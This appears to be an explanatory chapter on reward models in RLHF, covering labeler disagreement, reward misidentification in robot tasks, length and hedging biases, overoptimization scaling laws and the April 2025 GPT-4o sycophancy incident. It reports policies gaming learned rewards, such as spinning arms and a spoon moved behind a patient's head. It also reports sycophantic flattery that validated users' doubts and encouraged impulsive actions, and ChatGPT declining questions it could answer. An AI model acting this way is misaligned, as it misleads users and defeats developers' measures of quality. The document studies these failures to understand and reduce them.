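People may agree about most of what an assistant does. OpenAI's second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and hardly anyone who asks for a story wants a list of story assignments instead. But both groups came from the same two companies, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people with very different backgrounds would prefer. It is also weak evidence of agreement on the most divisive requests, because an average over all prompts can easily hide disagreement about a few of them.

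Bai and colleagues suggest that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could collect and publish comparisons for any developer to use, under rules that give more of society a say. This would make the choice of labelers more legitimate, but a single reward fitted to their answers would still favour the majority. Ouyang and colleagues point out that when a text mainly affects a minority group, it may be right to give that group's answers more weight, though somebody would have to decide which texts those are.

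The alternative is to learn more than one reward. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses data in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and describes two earlier methods that keep the goals apart. Reward Soup trains a model on each goal and then merges the models. Safe-RLHF maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harmfulness. In 2026, Torne and colleagues did something similar for robots by letting people name their own criteria. These methods make it easier to adjust the balance between goals, but people can still disagree about what counts as helpful. Evaluation also remains a weak point, because the main measure in the 2025 work is the judgment of a single language model, GPT-4o, which reflects a particular standard of helpfulness.

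Personalized reward models, the subject of *PersRM-R1* (2025), address disagreement between people more directly, but collecting enough data from each person is difficult. OpenAI's labelers each ranked answers to about 800 prompts on average, and few users would do that for their own assistant. Pretraining on public rankings could reduce the number of rankings needed, since it helped most when only 500 comparisons were available, though those came from shared data sets rather than one person.

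Even a perfect model of one user's preferences could reward answers that harm other people, which is the problem the harmlessness comparisons were meant to solve. Someone planning a bank robbery, for example, prefers a helpful answer, and that person's reward model doesn't include the preferences of the people in the bank. Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that adapt to different groups, but warn that such models could still affect everyone else.

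### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year.

For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with help from a model's suggestions. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. For the reward model, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives. Trainers then ranked these. OpenAI used PPO to train the policy against this reward model, and repeated the process several times.

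OpenAI also linked some of ChatGPT's faults to this training. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT was often too wordy, which OpenAI attributed to overoptimization and to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

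## Reward models that learn the wrong features

The longer answers that ChatGPT's trainers preferred often contain more information. A reward model can predict these choices by learning what makes an answer informative, or by learning that longer is better. Engineers limited this kind of mistake in the linear driving rewards by supplying only a few features. A deep network that reads every pixel or word can pick up thousands of properties, many of which correlate with people's choices without causing them.

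Researchers call a model's reliance on such a property instead of the real cause *causal confusion*. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for the same problem in a learned reward.

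### Two features that rise together

Suppose people prefer whichever answer has more useful facts, and every extra fact in the training data comes with an extra paragraph. A linear reward model scores the answers as

reward = w₁ × (useful facts) + w₂ × (paragraphs)

In every comparison, the preferred answer has one more fact and one more paragraph than the other, so the gap between their scores is w₁ + w₂. Any two weights that add up to 2 give the preferred answer the same 88 percent probability of being chosen, so they have the same loss. A penalty on the squared weights favours an even split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

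The choice of weights starts to matter when the policy finds ways to change one feature without the other:

| Change to an answer | Weights 2 and 0 | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more fact in a new paragraph | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One more fact, no new paragraph | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two new paragraphs of padding | 0 | 2 | 4 |

People would choose the extra fact over the padding, but with equal weights, the reward model predicts that 73 percent would choose the padding. Padding is also easier to write than facts, so a policy trained on this reward will probably produce a lot of it.

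Two features rarely coincide perfectly in real data, but a few exceptions may not help a reward model much in learning the right one. Suppose raters always preferred the answer with more facts, and that answer was the shorter one in 5 of 100 comparisons and the longer one in the rest. A reward model that looked only at length would still get 95 percent right, and it would do equally well on held-out comparisons from the same source.

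In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study a linear model of direct preference optimization, a related method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They describe two reasons why the model learns an irrelevant feature. Either the preferred answers contain more of that feature on average, or the feature is correlated with a real cause of the choice and so helps to predict it. Both depend on where the comparisons come from, so the problem can persist even with unlimited data from the same source.

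### Accurate rewards and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem systematically in simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

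Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert policy. They recorded the expert while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the runs varied widely in quality. A program then compared every pair of 324 runs by true reward, making 52,326 comparisons. The reward model was a small network with layers of 128 and 64 units. The researchers tested it on 1,770 comparisons from 60 other runs, then used it to train a policy for a million steps.

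| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the failed policies higher totals than the successful ones, for example 45 compared with 3 in Reacher. The failures therefore came from the reward model, not from the reinforcement learning algorithm that optimized the learned reward.

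In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. The training data contained a slight correlation between speed and true reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at the speeds in the training data, but a spinning arm reaches speeds far outside that range, where even a small weight produces a large predicted reward.

In Feeding, nearly all the recorded runs approached the patient's face from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance between them. The two match as long as the spoon is in front of the face. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

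More comparisons did not reliably help. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons in Reacher from 780 to 52,326, the reward model's test accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the policy's average true return fell from −13 to −43. In Feeding, more comparisons did help, and the success rate rose from 6 to 60 percent. In Half-Cheetah, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input, and 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward.

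### Distractors, noise and model size

Only five of the 13 numbers that describe a moment in Reacher affect the true reward. The other eight, such as joint angles and angular velocities, are *distractors*. Tien and colleagues removed them step by step and trained new reward models. The resulting policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors that remained. Removing distractors also raised test accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence that these features were irrelevant. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the main mistake involved a feature that affects the true reward.

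The researchers also made the labels noisier in several ways. One simulated judge answered according to the Bradley-Terry model instead of always choosing the better run, which made just under 3 percent of the labels wrong. Another skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. With these two judges, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies did far worse. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

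Ibarz and colleagues had found that wrong labels did little harm in most Atari games, even at rates of 5 to 10 percent. Their annotators kept comparing new clips during training, whereas Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons in advance. This may explain part of the difference in results.

Larger reward models weren't consistently better either. The researchers measured two reward models' distance from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. A network with three layers of 256 units was closer than the standard one in situations from the training data (0.210 compared with 0.233), but further away in situations that the trained policies reached (0.707 compared with 0.598).

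These experiments used synthetic labels and small networks that took lists of numbers as input, so the size of the effect may be different for text. But they show that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't establish that a reward model is safe to optimize, because those comparisons cover only the kind of behaviour that people or programs have already judged.

### Length, lists and hedging

In language, researchers can test for a shortcut by changing only one property of an answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, turn them into lists, or add jargon, flattery or vague claims. The model then rewrote each new version to remove the added property, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models and three chatbots acting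 as judges evaluated the same kinds of pairs.

The models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent. Across all five properties, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50 percent of pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for lists. People usually preferred the lists too, so a strong preference for a surface feature is not always a mistake.

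All four reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two contained a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one contained jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the training data, although the correlations alone don't prove that the imbalances caused the biases.

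Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. To test for length bias, they gave each model a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct answer of either about 170 or about 480 words. An unbiased model should reject the wrong answer equally often at either length. An older model did better when the correct answer was long, but several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the preference for length from the training data and had apparently overcorrected.

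The same models also penalized uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average, and all five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. OpenAI's researchers had suspected a bias toward hedging in InstructGPT, whose labelers had instructions to reward humility, so the direction of the bias evidently depends on the data.

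Other biases concern even smaller details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. Fein and colleagues found that scores depended on where an answer stood in a list of options and were weakly correlated with how typical the answer was of a particular language model's style. The correlation with style averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model.

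Ordinary benchmarks can miss these faults because their comparisons may contain the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used set of test comparisons, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. Length and formatting predicted it in one part of the benchmark, and apologetic refusals predicted it almost perfectly in the safety part. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on the hardest comparisons in another benchmark, which controls for style.

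### Biases from the pretrained model

A reward model for text starts from a pretrained network, so it already contains associations before it is trained on any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined these associations in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

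They compared ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of such questions. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. On the question of the greatest thing ever, one developer's Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and its Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, although both had trained on the same preferences.

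The probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words showed the same difference. To check whether preference training removes it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference, more than OpenAI had collected for its 2020 summarization work. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons.

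One-word answers are an unusual test, and few users would notice whether a chatbot ranks freedom above love. But the comparisons used in training mostly concern ordinary requests and probably contain little information about such values. The network is likely to keep its earlier associations wherever the comparisons don't train it to change them.

### Changing the comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons in which the real cause and the shortcut predict different preferences. Comparing new clips during training did this in Atari games. But in a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the current policy's runs up to 50 times, and the policy still did poorly while the reward model still had high test accuracy. New comparisons may help only if they happen to distinguish the real cause from the shortcut.

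Researchers can also construct the contrast, in the example with facts and paragraphs, by adding a paragraph of padding to an answer and labeling the two versions a tie. With equal weights, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of people prefer the longer version, but a tie means 50 percent. Training on this difference of 0.23 lowers the weight on paragraphs. The original comparisons still require a gap in reward between the answers, so the weight on facts rises to compensate.

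Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally. Their method therefore picks the ties with the largest predicted gaps, or those it estimates would most reduce the reliance on irrelevant features. They report that this takes fewer ties than random selection to achieve a similar reduction. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels the ties against the favoured style, with a weight that cancels that style's average advantage. This doesn't remove the problem if style and accuracy also vary together from pair to pair.

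Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had an added fault, such as jargon or vagueness. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed. The largest improvements were for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1). For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The original models already rated lists about as highly as people did, so training them to rate lists lower made them less accurate.

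These methods require someone to name the shortcut. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to avoid this by having a language model list the real causes of a good answer, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities at a time. To create ties, the program pairs two answers with an unrelated question that neither answers. Average accuracy on a standard set of test comparisons rose by up to 5.4 percent, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. The approach depends on the language model, so a bias in its list or rewrites could pass into the reward model.

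### Subtracting a known shortcut

Correcting the score afterwards, for instance by deducting points for length, takes less work. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The strongest penalty shortened its answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also became more confident in what it wrote, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

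This is probably because hedging takes extra words. The reward model already penalized hedging, and the length penalty added to the incentive to drop it. Removing one shortcut from the reward can therefore push the policy towards another.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening others. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a method has done this, because the trained policy may write answers unlike those in the set. They recommended optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring the quality, length and confidence of its answers and their agreement with the user.

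A correction for length can appear to work on one test but not on another. One published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers in a test set. But a policy improves its reward by choosing among answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before.

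Fein and colleagues remove the shortcut inside the network. They average the final embeddings of long correct answers, subtract the average for short ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. The program then deletes the part of every embedding that lies along this direction before computing the score:

corrected embedding = h − (p · h) × p

where h is the original embedding and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method also reduced the bias against hedging, but it didn't work for the tendency to agree with users, because the same direction carried useful information.

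A KL penalty is less specific because it discourages any unfamiliar behaviour. Tien and colleagues added one to the robots' reward, using a second network to estimate how far the policy had moved from the training data. The policies got worse, apparently because they also learned to exploit the second network's errors.

### Ensembles

An ensemble can expose a shortcut if its members score it differently. In the example, a reward model with weights of 2 and 0 and another with weights of 0 and 2 would give very different scores to padding, and the program could then lower the reward or ask a person. But if the same penalty on large weights leads every member to weights of 1 and 1, they will all make the same mistake, and because their scores agree, the ensemble won't expose it. Fein and colleagues point out that an ensemble also can't be used to remove a specific unwanted feature.

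The results of Christian and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble of reward models should start from different pretrained models, because members that share one are likely to share its biases. Their experiments did not test such an ensemble. It also wouldn't help with a bias in the comparisons, because every member would learn from the same ones.

### When the inputs leave something out

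An engineer who chooses the inputs by hand can exclude distractors, but may also exclude something that people care about. Tien and colleagues tested this in Feeding by hiding information about the food from the reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4.0 percent of the time. With the information included, the success rate was 97.3 percent. (That is well above the 60.3 percent in the main experiment, so the settings presumably differed.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The information was therefore needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

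Missing features may be easier to notice. Without the information about the food, the learned reward was far from the true one even on the training data, at a distance of 0.684 compared with 0.165. By contrast, noisy labels and larger networks had produced rewards that looked better on the training data but did worse elsewhere. More comparisons cannot supply a missing input, as Katz and colleagues found with their drivers, though they can in principle teach a network to ignore an irrelevant one.

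This favours giving the network too much information over giving it too little, provided that someone checks what the trained policy does. Hand-made features can still help. In Itch Scratching, the reward model had all the measurements it needed, but more data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. They could write this feature because they knew exactly what counted as a scratch. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good answer to most chatbot requests.

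## What happens when a reward model is optimized too hard

An error in a reward model does little harm until a policy is trained to maximize the model's score. In experiments with frozen Atari reward models in 2018 and summaries in 2020, true quality fell while the learned score kept rising, but neither experiment measured how the point where quality starts to fall depends on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing the human judges with a program.

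### A reward model as the judge

Each point on such a curve requires many human judgments, and fitting a formula requires many points. Gao and colleagues therefore let the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT stand in for the labelers and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They call it the *gold* reward model. The experiment had four steps:

1. A version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
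2. The gold model scores both answers, and the program labels the one with the higher score as better. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 serve only for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from the comparisons. These are the *proxies*.
4. The program optimizes a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the proxies, and the gold model scores the results.

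A proxy plays the role of the reward model in ordinary RLHF, and the gold model plays the role of the human raters. Gold scores cost almost nothing, so the researchers could track true quality throughout training. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

### Best-of-n sampling

They optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, as in the 2020 summarization work: the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The model's parameters never change, but picking answers this way still amounts to a new policy. An answer that scores higher than a fraction U of the model's answers comes out n × Uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as before. With n = 10, the very best answers become 10 times as frequent, while an answer in the middle of the range becomes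 about 50 times rarer. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence from the original model:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence from the original model is 1.4 nats when picking the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows slowly because every answer still comes from the original model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

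### Two formulas for the true reward

Gao and colleagues express the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The researchers tried several formulas and kept the two that fitted the data best. They note that the second can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The first, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

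Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen here for easy arithmetic. The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α / 2β = 2, so KL = 4 and R = α² / 4β = 1

A KL divergence of 4 corresponds to about 147 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
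| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Halving β would double both the peak's height and its distance d. But the new peak would lie at a KL divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million answers per prompt, too many to sample in practice.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β × d. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a modest improvement in the reward model moves it a long way. Raising α/β from 3 to 3.5 multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 2.7.

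### Why the true reward falls

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen and use two of them to explain most of their curves.

The milder one is noise. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer is then

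proxy score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the true quality and the noise in the proxy score have equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected quality of 1. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with α, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

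They attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the training data, such as extremely long ones, and they link this kind of failure mostly to β.

### Larger reward models and more data

With the amount of data fixed, both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. The researchers could therefore predict how high the true reward would get with a proxy of a given size.

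More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Their average loss on test pairs was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons, while random guessing gives 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 four times only lowered the loss to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not seem to need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold, but that may be specific to this setup, because it contradicted some other results inside OpenAI.

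Proxies with the same test loss seemed about equally robust to optimization, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data, although Gao and colleagues call the evidence weak. Tien and colleagues did not find this pattern with their robots, where rewards with higher test accuracy sometimes produced worse policies. One difference is that Gao's proxies all learned from complete answers by a language model that could already do the task reasonably well.

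A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

### What the KL penalty did

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given distance from the initial model but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. The penalty also made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping earlier would have done.

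On this evidence, the penalty controls how far along the curve a policy goes but doesn't change the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's clipping also limits how fast the policy moves, even without a penalty. It seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did, and they could not explain why. Their result is consistent with the 2019 experiments, in which a policy trained on a sentiment score alone ended up writing gibberish, because a run without a penalty can also avoid gibberish if it stops early enough.

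### The straight line at Anthropic

A few months earlier, Bai and colleagues had plotted their assistant's reward against the square root of the KL divergence and found an approximately straight line. This is the expected mathematical relationship for small changes to a policy. In the earlier example with two continuations, raising the share of the better one from 20 to 25 percent gives a KL divergence of 0.007, and raising it to 30 percent gives 0.028. Doubling the gain in reward increases the divergence about fourfold, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence.

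Bai and colleagues concluded that most of their training stayed in this range of small changes. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given distance. They hoped that such regularities would help detect unexpected behaviour during training.

Their line shows the learned score, though. Gao's proxy scores also ended up growing roughly in proportion to d, while the gold scores on the same runs bent downwards. A developer who sees only the straight line can't tell whether the answers are still getting better.

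### What a synthetic judge leaves out

One of Gao's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 1,000, the top answer by proxy score described a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. Of 30,000, the top answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, which makes it a better answer than the sponge by the standard of this experiment.

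The gold model is a neural network trained on the choices of InstructGPT's labelers, and it makes mistakes. The proxies share its architecture and learned from its labels, so when an answer exploits an error common to both, the gold model scores it as good. Real overoptimization could therefore begin earlier than the curves show. The gold model's labels also lacked the noise in human choices. The experiment leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

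### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That difference mattered in an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on 28 April.

The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

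OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the days after the release, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of its training, so it is unclear how much of the signal was new.

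A small change in weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, since neither post gives the real weights.

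OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Results from a trial with a small number of users were mostly positive. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

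### Do people prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the comparisons used to train assistants favor answers that agree with the user. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3 percent of people's choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and the data also rewarded truthfulness.

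"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts to agree convincingly with the misconception. The reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower in 45 percent of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

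Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and gave feedback biased towards what they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so preference training can't be its only cause.

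In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers that agree with the belief than among answers that correct it.

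Optimizing a reward with a KL penalty of strength β favors answers in proportion to exp(reward/β), so a type of answer can become more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, every correction scores 1, and one in ten agreeing answers scores 4 while the rest score 0. With β = 4, agreement falls slightly, to 19 percent. With β = 1, it rises to 37 percent, because the few agreeing answers that score 4 get much more weight.

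Shapira and colleagues then took many prompts containing a mistake and used public reward models to score 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. The overall effect of optimization on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

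Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. They measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three collections of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

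The differences were often largest where the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This weakens the general claim that people reward flattery. It also suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters a great deal, although the researchers did not train models on the three collections to see the effect.

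They found a larger effect outside training, where placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, and by 21 points in the most sensitive one. OpenAI had reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles in this test were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how much memory contributed to the sycophancy in April 2025.

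### From the curves to the incident

Gao's experiments support criticizing OpenAI's trial with users for relying on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These measures are close to the signal that the update had added, and a policy's score on the signal it was trained on is poor evidence of its quality. The expert testers' impressions were more independent of that signal.

We can't tell from the curves whether GPT-4o had passed a peak, because OpenAI has published neither KL divergences nor reward scores for the update. OpenAI also described a change in the mix of rewards, not longer training on the same one. Using a larger reward model and more data may not work outside the laboratory either. In the experiments, this brings the proxy closer to the gold model, which is right by definition. But the users in the trial liked the update, and a larger reward model trained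 on more of their ratings would have predicted those ratings better, including any preference for being agreed with.

Stopping optimization early may not prevent sycophancy, even though true reward rises before it falls in Gao's experiments. Shapira and colleagues show that if agreeing answers have a higher average reward, sycophancy increases as soon as optimization begins. The answers may improve in other ways at the same time, which makes the increase harder to notice in an overall score.

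The thumbs-up data may have had another weakness, because ChatGPT users were rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that comparisons favour agreement more when the judge also wrote the prompt, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that share it. Sharma's crowdworkers, by contrast, judged answers to other people's misconceptions. Nobody seems to have tested the suggestion directly.

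### Mitigations tested by 2026

New comparisons during training had helped in Atari games and in Anthropic's weekly updates. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate by how much. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the true reward becomes

R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Five stages therefore add 1.6 × β × d. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be added together. It also implies that new comparisons help only with the failures described by β, not those caused by noise.

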